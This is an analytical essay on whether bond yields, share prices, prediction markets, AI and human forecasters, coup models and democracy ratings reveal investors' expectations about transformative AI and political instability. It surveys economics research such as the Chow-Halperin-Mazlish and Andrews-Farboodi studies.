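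The Texas governor's race was one of the most important contests for AI companies, because states and local governments decide much of what happens to data centres, and a governor can act without Congress or the risk of a Trump veto. Yet by election day bettors had traded $251 million on which party would control Congress and only $21 million on the Texas governor.

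## Bond yields and the release of AI models

The November 2026 sell-off hit companies that build AI or supply the equipment for it. US government bonds have no such connection to AI, but their prices depend on how much investors value a dollar ten or thirty years from now, which depends on how rich and how safe they expect to be by then. If investors thought AI would transform the economy or end human life, long-term bond yields should reflect it. Economists have looked for signs of this in the level of yields and in how yields move when companies release new AI models.

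### Why fast growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument about the level of yields in January 2023. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some would rather borrow. People who expect humanity to be extinct in ten years have no reason to save either. In both cases borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise. In its simplest form,

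r = ρ + δ + σ × g.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much less people value a purchase just because it comes a year later), δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending from year to year. Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ, but the equation is easier to follow with δ separate.

With impatience of 1%, a σ of 1, no risk of extinction and growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A rate of 6% could come from 5% growth and no risk of extinction, or from 2% growth and a 3% yearly chance of extinction, so the rate alone can't distinguish faster growth from a higher risk of extinction.

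Chow and colleagues then put published AI forecasts into a fuller model. They assumed that the yearly chance of transformative AI would rise from 2% to 4%, for a total chance of about 45% by 2043. If it arrived, it would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, the 30-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there were no prospect of such AI. Changing the chance of extinction to 0% or 100% made little difference, giving rates of 5.8% and 6.3%.

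The 30-year real yield on US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors are well informed and transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors are wrong and anyone who knows better can profit by betting that yields will rise. A rise of 3 percentage points would cut the value of privately held US government bonds, then about $17 trillion, by roughly 12%, or $2 trillion. The three economists doubted that professional traders would overlook so much money, so they leaned towards the first possibility.

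Some evidence links real interest rates to growth. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports a similar link in surveys of forecasters from 89 countries. But growth in these data is mostly a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed what interest rates do when people expect growth of 30% a year.

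There are no data on extinction, so the evidence comes from how individuals behave when they expect to die sooner. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more. This is decent evidence that people who expect short lives invest less, but much weaker evidence of how the risk of extinction would affect government bond yields.

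Real yields have risen since the original post. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought it was still far too low for investors to be expecting 30% growth soon. The rise since 2022 is about 1.15 percentage points, roughly what the 2023 model predicts if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043.

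But other causes could explain the whole rise. Halperin himself attributes it to the fight against inflation. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists inflation, doubts about the Federal Reserve, the national debt and borrowing by AI companies. Horwich's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that spending on data centres is pushing rates up while weak investment in housing pulls them down. The level of yields is good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within a decade or so, but weak evidence about anything milder.

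### Why rates might stay low anyway

A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* objected that no analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10% so that clients can spend their savings sooner. Even if a few well-informed people spent more, interest rates would not move, because they depend on how much millions of people save.

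Chow and colleagues reply that a trader who bets on higher yields doesn't have to wait for transformative AI, because she profits as soon as other investors come to share her view. That works if there are years of warning before the transformation. If AI went from harmless to lethal in a few days, bond yields would not have time to rise and she would not profit.

Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, questions whether growth makes future money less valuable. Growth can bring new and better goods as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar in 2045 could buy a treatment that adds years of healthy life, many people would rather have the dollar in 2045 than now. They would save more, and interest rates would fall as transformative AI approached. The 2023 paper accepts only that new goods could stop faster growth from raising rates, but extinction risk would still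 push them up.

Real interest rates also depend on how the gains from AI are distributed. Suppose a worker with the impatience and σ used above sees an even chance that AI will raise her income by 30% next year or cut it by 20%. Her expected income growth is 5%, which would imply a real rate of about 6% if that growth were certain. But a dollar is worth much more to her after a pay cut than after a raise, so she would be willing to lend at a real rate of about zero.

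Chow and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, and if they expect to get richer they will want to save less. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite. In that model, households compete for wealth before AI arrives because their wealth at that point decides how much AI labour they will control, and this competition pushes interest rates up to 10–16%. Theory alone evidently doesn't settle whether AI should raise or lower yields, because the answer depends on the details of the model.

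### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in yields rather than their level. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, beginning with the release of ChatGPT. They chose these four companies because their models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard.

On average, US government bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Investors may have had early information about the models, because AI companies often let outsiders try a model before releasing it. METR, a group that tests AI systems, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

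Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so a single date could be three trading days before one release and twelve after another. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated a separate effect for each day from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after it, and assumed that the effects of neighbouring releases add up.

They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events without staking money. One of its questions is when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, handle general robotic tasks and do well on tests of knowledge. The typical forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases and to a later date around the time of 13.

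Yields move every day for many reasons, so it is hard to show that falls of this size are not due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi first replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. They then kept the real dates and shifted the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for companies that time their releases in response to each other, but it left out every release after 7 July 2025 because there was not enough later data. The table shows how likely a result at least as strong would be if releases had no effect, after a correction for the number of bonds examined.

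| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 that moved the forecast later | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| 13 that moved the forecast later | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

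The evidence that yields fall in the weeks close to a release that moved the forecast earlier is fairly strong. The evidence that they stay lower for six weeks is weaker, because more unrelated news affects yields over a longer window. Over the shorter window, 20-year yields tended to fall more when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount, with a rank correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). Over the longer window the correlation was 0.17, which could easily be chance.

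To check whether a few dates explained the results, Andrews and Farboodi recalculated them leaving out each possible set of one, two or three releases in turn. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude, for example, came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and frightened investors for reasons unrelated to AI. Yields still fell around the releases that moved the forecast earlier, although omitting some combinations left the fall too small to distinguish from chance. At long maturities, the falls also stood out against random dates drawn only from days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or large technology conferences.

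Oddly, yields did not rise around the releases that moved the forecast later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were still good news, only less good. Metaculus also asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around the releases that moved the first forecast later and 1.3 points around the others. But the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the earliest releases.

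The asset manager PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?* also reports that yields fell around major model releases, but it must cover many of the same dates, so it adds little independent support.

### Open models, opposite results

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. All of the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied releases from late 2022 to 2025, 24 of them closed and 23 open, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by roughly 10 around the open ones. The pooled effect was about zero.

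Releases of open and closed models are both evidence that AI is advancing, but bond yields respond to them differently, so it is hard to argue that yields fall because of AI progress itself. Björkegren checked whether this was because open models tend to lag behind the best closed ones, or because many are Chinese, and neither seemed to matter. One possibility is that investors expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open ones to spread the gains. Another is that open models lead many ordinary companies to borrow and build their own systems, which raises the demand for loans.

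The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain half of the result, because in some of Björkegren's tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier, but with less statistical certainty. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later, but that difference is central to Andrews and Farboodi's case. He had fewer closed releases, and with samples this small, a few dates could explain the disagreement.

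### What the fall could mean

An economics blog summed up the answer in a 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which asked whether markets believe in transformative AI, as "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously. Both versions report a fall in yields, but the newer one gives more weight to other explanations for it.

The negative reading comes from the interest-rate formula. To apply it, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, the rates for lending in particular future years that today's yields imply. For years more than ten years away, their model gives

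change in forward rate ≈ σ × (change in expected growth) + (change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome) − ½ × σ² × n × (change in uncertainty about growth),

where n is the number of years beyond the tenth. An extreme outcome is one after which money no longer matters, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want. Greater uncertainty would lower rates more for distant years than for nearer ones, because n is larger. The estimated fall was about 0.098 percentage points however distant the year, so uncertainty seems to have played little part.

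With σ set at 2, this means each release lowered expected growth by about 0.049 points a year (0.098 ÷ 2), or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some mixture. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Both are hard to believe. The yearly chance could only fall by 2.9 points if it started at 2.9% or more, and a yearly chance of 2.9% comes to almost 60% over 30 years. The real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 seems too high for that. Adding up the falls may also be wrong, since investors learn about AI between releases, and real yields were higher in March 2026 than at the end of 2022.

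The alternatives allow investors to expect faster growth and still accept lower yields. Each one implies a different kind of politics.

| What investors might come to expect | Why yields would fall | A political future that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | People save more because they will be poorer than they had hoped | AI disappoints, or voters and governments block it |
| Lower odds of extinction or limitless wealth | Saving for the distant future is worthwhile again | Governments keep AI under control |
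| Fast growth but lower pay for many | Bondholders who live on wages save in case they lose them | Mass job losses and angry voters |
| Fast growth with most gains going to the rich | Rich households save more of their income | Wealth and influence become concentrated during a boom |
| Fast growth that raises tax revenue | US government debt becomes safer | The state can afford to compensate the losers |

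Maresca's 2026 model is an example of the third row, in which AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets and away from people who buy safe bonds. The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed the fourth, in which wealthy households save much of their gains from a boom in AI shares. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much differently around releases than on other dates. That counts somewhat against Caballero's explanation, which depends on investors' gains, but share prices swing so much that a modest gain would be easy to miss.

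Kung, Lustig and Paron make the argument about tax in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Under the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, when US growth slows, federal spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of lost tax revenue. When growth speeds up, most of the extra revenue is therefore available to repay lenders. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in. At that rate, a fall of 10 basis points needs only about 0.014 points of extra growth a year, which is much easier to believe than the other revisions.

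This explanation assumes that Congress will keep the money. Kung and colleagues point out that Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and soon used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. The direct evidence doesn't support the explanation either. If releases made US debt safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year insurance. Yields on five-year bonds did fall, so the insurance's short term doesn't fully explain the lack of a pattern.

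Fear of political trouble could also lower yields. If investors expected a depression or a violent struggle for power, but thought the US government would still pay its debts in money that kept its value, they would pay more for its bonds. Long-term yields rose in July 2025 when investors thought the president was about to fire the chair of the Federal Reserve, presumably because that threatened the value of the dollar. A fall in yields is therefore consistent with expecting either calm or upheaval in which the government stays solvent.

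### Futures in which nobody collects

Extinction is especially hard to see in prices because no asset pays anyone afterwards. In the pricing rule V = E[M × Y], where M is the value today of a dollar in a given future and Y is the payment, M is zero after extinction. It is also zero if AI makes everyone so rich that another dollar is useless. If x is the chance of such an outcome before the payment date, the rule becomes

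V = (1 − x) × (average of M × Y over the futures in which money still matters).

Suppose two bonds that mature in twenty years trade at 40 and 50, and investors raise their estimate of the probability of extinction before then from zero to 10%. The prices fall to 36 and 45. Every other asset that pays on the same date also loses 10%, so comparing their prices can't show whether investors think extinction is more likely or have just become more impatient. A contract that paid out on extinction would not help, because nobody would pay anything for it even if they thought extinction was certain.

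In the same arithmetic, the ratio of the two bond prices stays at 0.8 when x changes, so any change in the ratio must come from something else. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary US government bonds with inflation-linked ones of the same maturity. Around the releases, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at long maturities, and the change was marginally significant from nine years onwards.

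Changes in the odds of extinction or limitless wealth therefore cannot explain all of the fall in yields. They could explain part of it, since the check does not test the portion of the move that the two bonds share. The direction of the change suggests that investors expected lower inflation in the long run, which could come from cheaper goods or a weaker economy.

### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are a poor guide to expected growth, even though high prices for AI companies' shares look like a sign of optimism. If the interest rate is r and dividends grow at g forever, a share is worth 1 ÷ (r − g) times its yearly dividend. With a σ of 1 and no risk of extinction, r − g equals impatience, ρ, so faster growth leaves the price unchanged. With a σ of 2 and impatience of 1%, raising growth from 2% to 5% cuts the price from about 33 times the dividend to 17, because interest rates rise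 by more than growth. Extinction risk lowers share prices whatever σ is.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives a reason why fear of AI could raise the prices of AI shares. His model includes a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it. The household then consumes 75% as much as before (1.5 × 0.5), and a dollar becomes about three times as valuable to it. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth. Because AI shares pay out most when the household needs money most, it will pay extra for them, much as people pay for fire insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of the leap, AI shares trade at roughly twice the price of other shares for the same dividend.

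The insurance is incomplete because much of the wealth from AI would go to founders' stakes, private companies and firms that do not exist yet, none of which the household can buy. If it could buy them, most of the premium on AI shares would disappear. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let the public buy shares in one such company, which in Chen's model should slightly reduce the premium on the AI shares that were already trading. A higher chance that the leap kills everyone also reduces the premium, because the insurance is worthless if nobody survives.

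Chen's numbers illustrate how the mechanism could work and are not estimates. AI agents wrote everything after the preface. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, warns that one of the paper's formal results is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. According to that result, a household that cannot insure itself may want to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. This is a plausible reason for people who own few shares to vote for limits on AI, although the voters who backed limits on data centres in November 2026 also had electricity bills to consider.

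If Chen is right, AI shares could rise as investors grow more worried about mass unemployment. They would then be an even worse warning sign of instability than Chile's share index in 1973, which rose because a coup had protected shareholders. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual movement in Nvidia's share price around model releases, which doesn't support the idea, but a single volatile share is a weak test.

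### Could prices isolate the risk of seizure?

Expropriation, when a government or a new ruler takes property without paying its full value, differs from extinction in a way that matters for prices. Money still has value afterwards, and somebody still collects. An asset that the ruler can seize should therefore lose value relative to one that he can't. For two assets that promise the same payment on the same date,

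price of the exposed asset ÷ price of the protected asset = 1 − q × L,

where q is the market-implied probability of seizure and L is the share of the payment that the owner would lose. If a protected bond trades at 60 and an otherwise identical exposed bond at 57, the ratio is 0.95. Owners who expected to lose everything in a seizure would be giving it a probability of about 5%. Extinction risk cancels out of the ratio, along with impatience and expected growth, so the comparison removes most of what makes bond yields so hard to interpret.

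Comparing assets that differ mainly in their exposure to politics can roughly identify political risk after the fact. During Peru's failed coup of 2022, for example, domestic companies' shares swung more than those of foreign companies operating there. Such a pair is harder to find for AI. Andrews and Farboodi's nearest comparisons are between US government and corporate bonds, and between the dollar and other currencies. Corporate bond spreads widened after releases that moved the Metaculus forecast later, and the dollar showed no strong pattern. But these assets differ in many ways besides their exposure to politics, and worries about the profits of heavily indebted AI companies could explain the wider spreads.

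A specific proposal would make a better test than a general fear. Senator Bernie Sanders argued in 2026 that the public should own half of the big AI companies. If Congress took up a similar bill that applied only to companies above a certain size, a researcher could compare the shares of companies just above the threshold with those of similar companies just below it on days when the bill's chances changed. A 4% chance of losing half the company without compensation would lower the larger companies' shares by only 2%, which is less than many technology shares move on an ordinary day. The method would need several such days, or a much higher chance of the bill passing, to detect an effect.

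The risk of assets being seized by someone who had used AI to take power would be even harder to measure. The protected asset would have to be beyond the new ruler's reach, such as a share in a foreign company listed abroad, and its price would also depend on exchange rates, foreign politics and whether the ruler's AI systems made the company obsolete. AI shares might be the most likely target for seizure and also, in Chen's model, the best insurance against losing one's job to AI. If investors came to fear both more, the two effects would push the price in opposite directions, and it might hardly move.

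## Other indicators of political instability

A share price reflects expected profits, interest rates and investors' aversion to risk as well as any political forecast. Indicators that measure politics more directly include contracts that pay out if a named event happens, forecasts by people and AI systems with no money at stake, statistical models of coups and wars, counts of newspaper articles, experts' ratings of democracy, and opinion polls.

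Judging an indicator requires both the share of real events it predicted and the share of its warnings that came true. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because political disasters are rare, so an indicator that never gave a warning would nearly always be right.

### Prediction markets and events without a date

Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before the result, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. But *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no contracts have ended in "no", so pricing all of them below 50 cents would have scored 74%.

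The three researchers instead measured how high prices were before events that did happen. From 3,686 contracts on geopolitical conflicts, they identified 208 unscheduled events, such as military strikes and ceasefires, and used an AI agent to find the first news report of each. One day before that report, the main contract traded at 50 cents or more for 109 of the 193 events that had one, or 56%. For 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose dates traders knew in advance, the figure was 100%.

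A week ahead, the figure for geopolitical events was 43%, and the main contract did not yet exist for 76 of the 208 events. Prices gave the best warning of talks and meetings, with a median of 97 cents the day before, compared with 32 cents for military strikes and ceasefires. Diplomats usually announce their meetings in advance, while armies hide their attacks, and a coup or an emergency order is more like an attack in this respect.

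Deadlines make the prices easy to misread. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, a contract on a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, one with a deadline of 31 March at 63 cents, and one with a deadline of 31 December at 75 cents. Someone who saw only the March price might have thought an attack was imminent. But that price covered 38 days. If a strike was equally likely on each of them, the chance of one within a week was

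1 − (1 − 0.63)^(7/38) ≈ 17%,

which is close to the 20 cents on the February contract. Traders then lost faith in the right date, and the February contract was down to 7 cents the day before the strike.

Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in such prices concerned when an event would happen. They also tested using the prices to warn of events within seven days. Treating a price of 50 cents or more on the nearest suitable contract as a warning gave warnings on 43.5% of the days when an event was less than a week away, but only 24.1% of all the warnings came true. Combining the prices for all the deadlines, as in the calculation above, gave warnings on 18.8% of those days, and 44.5% of all the warnings came true.

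Prediction market prices are also less reliable on political questions than on other topics. In Le's data from Kalshi, the price of a political contract differed from how often the event happened by about 12 cents on average, compared with roughly 2 cents or less for sport, finance, weather, cryptocurrency and entertainment. Large political trades on Kalshi were made at worse prices than small ones, so a large bet does not by itself show that the trader is well informed.

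### Why distant dates distort the price

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years, cash earns 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest. Let p be the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Betting against it costs 1 − p and pays $1 with a probability of 90%. The same money held as cash would grow by a factor of 1.04^5, or 1.217. The bet therefore beats cash only if

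0.90 > (1 − p) × 1.217, which means p > 0.26.

If the event has a 10% chance, the contract can trade as high as 26 cents before a well-informed trader gains by betting against it. Buying it beats holding cash only below about 8 cents. Between those prices, a trader who knows the true probability has no reason to trade, so informed trading does not push the price back to 10 cents. Even if the event were impossible, the upper limit would be about 18 cents, so the contract could still trade at 15 cents. With ten years to run, the limit for the 10% event rises to 39 cents.

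Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a company blog post, compares the prices of a contract on an American football team winning the next championship, about nine months away. The contract cost 8.5 cents on Kalshi and 10.5 cents on Polymarket, which paid no interest on it. If the true chance was 8.5%, betting against the team on Polymarket would have beaten a government bond only if the contract there had cost more than about 11.4 cents. Traders could see the gap but had no profitable way to close it.

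Paying interest solves most of this problem. Kalshi now pays 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions to customers in the United States who keep an average balance of at least $250. In the five-year example, the range of prices at which nobody gains by trading shrinks from 8–26 cents to about 10–12 cents. Interest also changes who has a reason to take part. Without it, a bettor can gain only what another bettor loses, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* notes, whereas a holder of shares or bonds can expect a return for waiting.

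Polymarket was much more selective, paying 4% interest on just 13 sets of contracts in March 2026. Four were about the 2028 US presidential election, and the other nine were about the 2026 midterms or events before 2027, such as Vladimir Putin leaving office. Both exchanges can change their rates at any time, so a trader who takes a ten-year position cannot count on the interest.

### Insiders on the exchanges

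Some traders know in advance when an event will happen. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, describes six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million betting on the strike on Iran. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news, when prices implied a 17% chance of a strike. Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 contracts and flagged 210,718 pairs of a trader and a contract as suspicious. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million. Profit was one of the five signs used to flag them, so their high success rate is partly a result of the method.

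*Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, uses a simpler test. On Polymarket's military and defence contracts, more than half of the bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less succeeded. If the prices had been accurate, no more than about 35% should have. The analysis also found that professional traders seem to copy likely insiders, which should move the price faster.

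The warning still comes late. Among the geopolitical events Fan and colleagues studied, the share priced at 50 cents or more rose from 56% a day before the first report to 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. Part of that rise may be due to earlier reports that the search missed. The researchers also found that recent buying by new accounts, very large accounts or accounts with a good record on dates added nothing useful beyond the current price to forecasts for the next one or three days. Watching for leaks would probably give only hours of warning, which may be enough time to move soldiers but not to change a law.

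Vague wording can also make it hard to measure how much of a price move came before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tried to do this for 12,708 contracts on subjects where insiders are likely, but only 88 gave a usable figure. Among 32 contracts with documented insider trading, the method worked for one. Fourteen of the others failed because the question depended on a word such as "strike" or "custody" that does not fix a single moment. A contract on whether someone had used AI to seize power would be much harder to word precisely.

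Nechepurenko also cites a study in which 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of Polymarket's prices towards the right answer. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, by a co-author of that study, attributes the markets' accuracy to this informed minority rather than to the wisdom of crowds. If that is right, a contract's price is little more than an average of guesses when no informed person trades it.

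### Forecasters with no money at stake

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus avoid the interest problem because nobody has to lock up money. AI systems there have almost caught up with people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time.

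The score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that each side gave to what happened. A 20-point gap means that the professionals typically gave the right answer about 22% more probability, for example 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point gap is equivalent to giving it 50.1% instead of 50%. The choice of AI systems matters a lot, though, because a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals.

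A second contest supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

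Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI forecast therefore adds little where there is a busy market.

AI forecasting is useful for questions that no exchange has listed, as was the case with the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models. An AI system can cheaply answer thousands of unusual questions, including ones written by other AI systems. But forecasting contests mostly use questions that resolve within months, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts for 2035 would be.

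### Models of coups and conflict

Statistical models can estimate the risk of coups and wars from the conditions that preceded past ones. Students at the London School of Economics (LSE) tested such models on data from 150 countries covering 1980 to 2024. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* reports that rapid changes in political and economic conditions predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. The armed forces' influence in government was more than six times as important as the next factor, while economic growth and inflation mattered little by themselves.

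To detect rapid change, the students compared each country with its own past:

z = (current risk − the country's average risk) ÷ the usual size of its swings.

In 2024 Haiti's estimated coup risk was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not especially high, but its z was 1.57. Weeks later came what the students count as a coup. This is limited evidence that z can warn of coups, because if risk varied from year to year in a bell curve, z would exceed 1.57 in about 6% of years, or in about nine of the 150 countries in an average year. The students give no overall figures for hits and false alarms. Their models also missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. They accept that measures of this kind cannot detect crises that grow out of political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms.

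An older model does have a published hit rate. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) combined seven statistical models to forecast when a leader would lose power outside the normal rules. In the test, such changes occurred in only eight of 3,772 country-months. The combined model caught about a quarter of them, and about half of its warnings came within six months of a change. With so few events, one more hit or miss would move the share caught by about 12 percentage points. The model's accuracy was 99.2%, lower than the 99.8% it would have scored by always predicting no change.

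Its forecast for April to September 2014 put Ukraine first at 28%, Bosnia second at 19% and Thailand fifth at 6%. In May a court removed Thailand's prime minister, and the army seized power two weeks later. The 20 highest probabilities add up to about 1.2, which implies roughly one such change among those countries. The forecast is therefore good for choosing 20 countries to study but a poor guide to which government will fall.

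A model that covers the whole world can raise many false alarms, because few countries are about to become unstable at any given time. *A global model for forecasting political instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues) used data from 1955 to 2003 to distinguish countries that became unstable from those that did not, two years ahead and with over 80% accuracy. Suppose 3% of 150 countries are about to become unstable and a model classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would identify three or four of the four or five countries at risk and raise about 29 false alarms. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that Goldstone's model did relatively poorly in later years, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A model built on past coups and civil wars may do even worse if AI creates a new cause of instability.

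The ViEWS project forecasts deaths from armed conflict for countries and for small squares on a map. Such forecasts are strongest where people are already fighting. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) acknowledges that a single predicted number is not very informative before large-scale violence in a place with little previous violence, when a warning would be most useful. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reports that, near the border of Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, and only seven squares had that many. This example comes from the developers of a rival model, who had an interest in choosing an unflattering one.

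| Warning | Looks ahead | Share of events caught | Share of warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, nearest contract at 50 cents or more | 7 days | 43.5% | 24.1% |
| Polymarket, all deadlines combined | 7 days | 18.8% | 44.5% |
| Combined model of leadership changes, 2012–14 | 6 months | about 25% | about 50% |
| ViEWS, one border region, 2023 | 6 months | at most 7 of 7 squares | at most 7 of 19 squares |

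The methods can't be ranked from this table because its rows cover different kinds of events. But no method has both figures above 50%.

Public coup forecasts can also lapse. CoupCast, which used machine learning to forecast coups, moved from a foundation to a university in 2021 and was still preparing a relaunch for spring 2025.

### Counting newspaper articles

Economists measure uncertainty about economic policy by counting newspaper articles that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy word such as "regulation". The geopolitical risk index that Gamboa-Estrada and Romero compared with bond spreads similarly counts articles about military tension. Such an index can rise before an event only if journalists anticipate the event.

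Newspaper coverage often gives earlier warning of war than bond yields do. Chadefaux's study of bond yields found that investors underestimated the danger until fighting began. He had earlier built a weekly index of tension from newspaper articles going back to 1900, which tended to rise more than a year before wars between states. Using only the articles available at the time, he could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. Fan and colleagues cite later work by Mueller and Rauh, who forecast conflict from newspaper text and found new violence hardest to predict in places with no recent violence.

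News-based indices cannot warn of a secret plot, or of a decision that officials make in a day, such as the ban on Anthropic's models, because journalists have nothing to report beforehand. General indices may also miss AI politics, since Shen's measure of AI news was almost uncorrelated with the index of economic policy uncertainty. An index of AI news alone would rise with every product launch, so a researcher would have to separate articles about proposed rules from the rest.

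### Experts' ratings of democracy

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden asks several thousand experts to rate elections, courts, the press and other institutions in almost every country. These ratings are the most direct measure of slow institutional decline, but they are published late. The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* covers 2025 and concludes that the world's democratic gains since 1978 have disappeared.

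The V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* uses V-Dem data to estimate each country's chance of falling at least one step within two years on a four-step scale: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. Its published estimates cover 2022–2023. Each step is a large change, so a country's courts could weaken for years without the country dropping a step.

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have questioned whether the recent decline in democracy is real. They looked at records that need little judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. One explanation is that experts have become gloomier and now rate the same conduct lower. V-Dem researchers replied that such records have biases too, since a ruler can weaken an opposition party without cancelling a vote, and that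 they see little evidence that their experts have become gloomier. The dispute matters most for small changes in a rating, because both kinds of measure fall when a government jails its opponents and closes newspapers.

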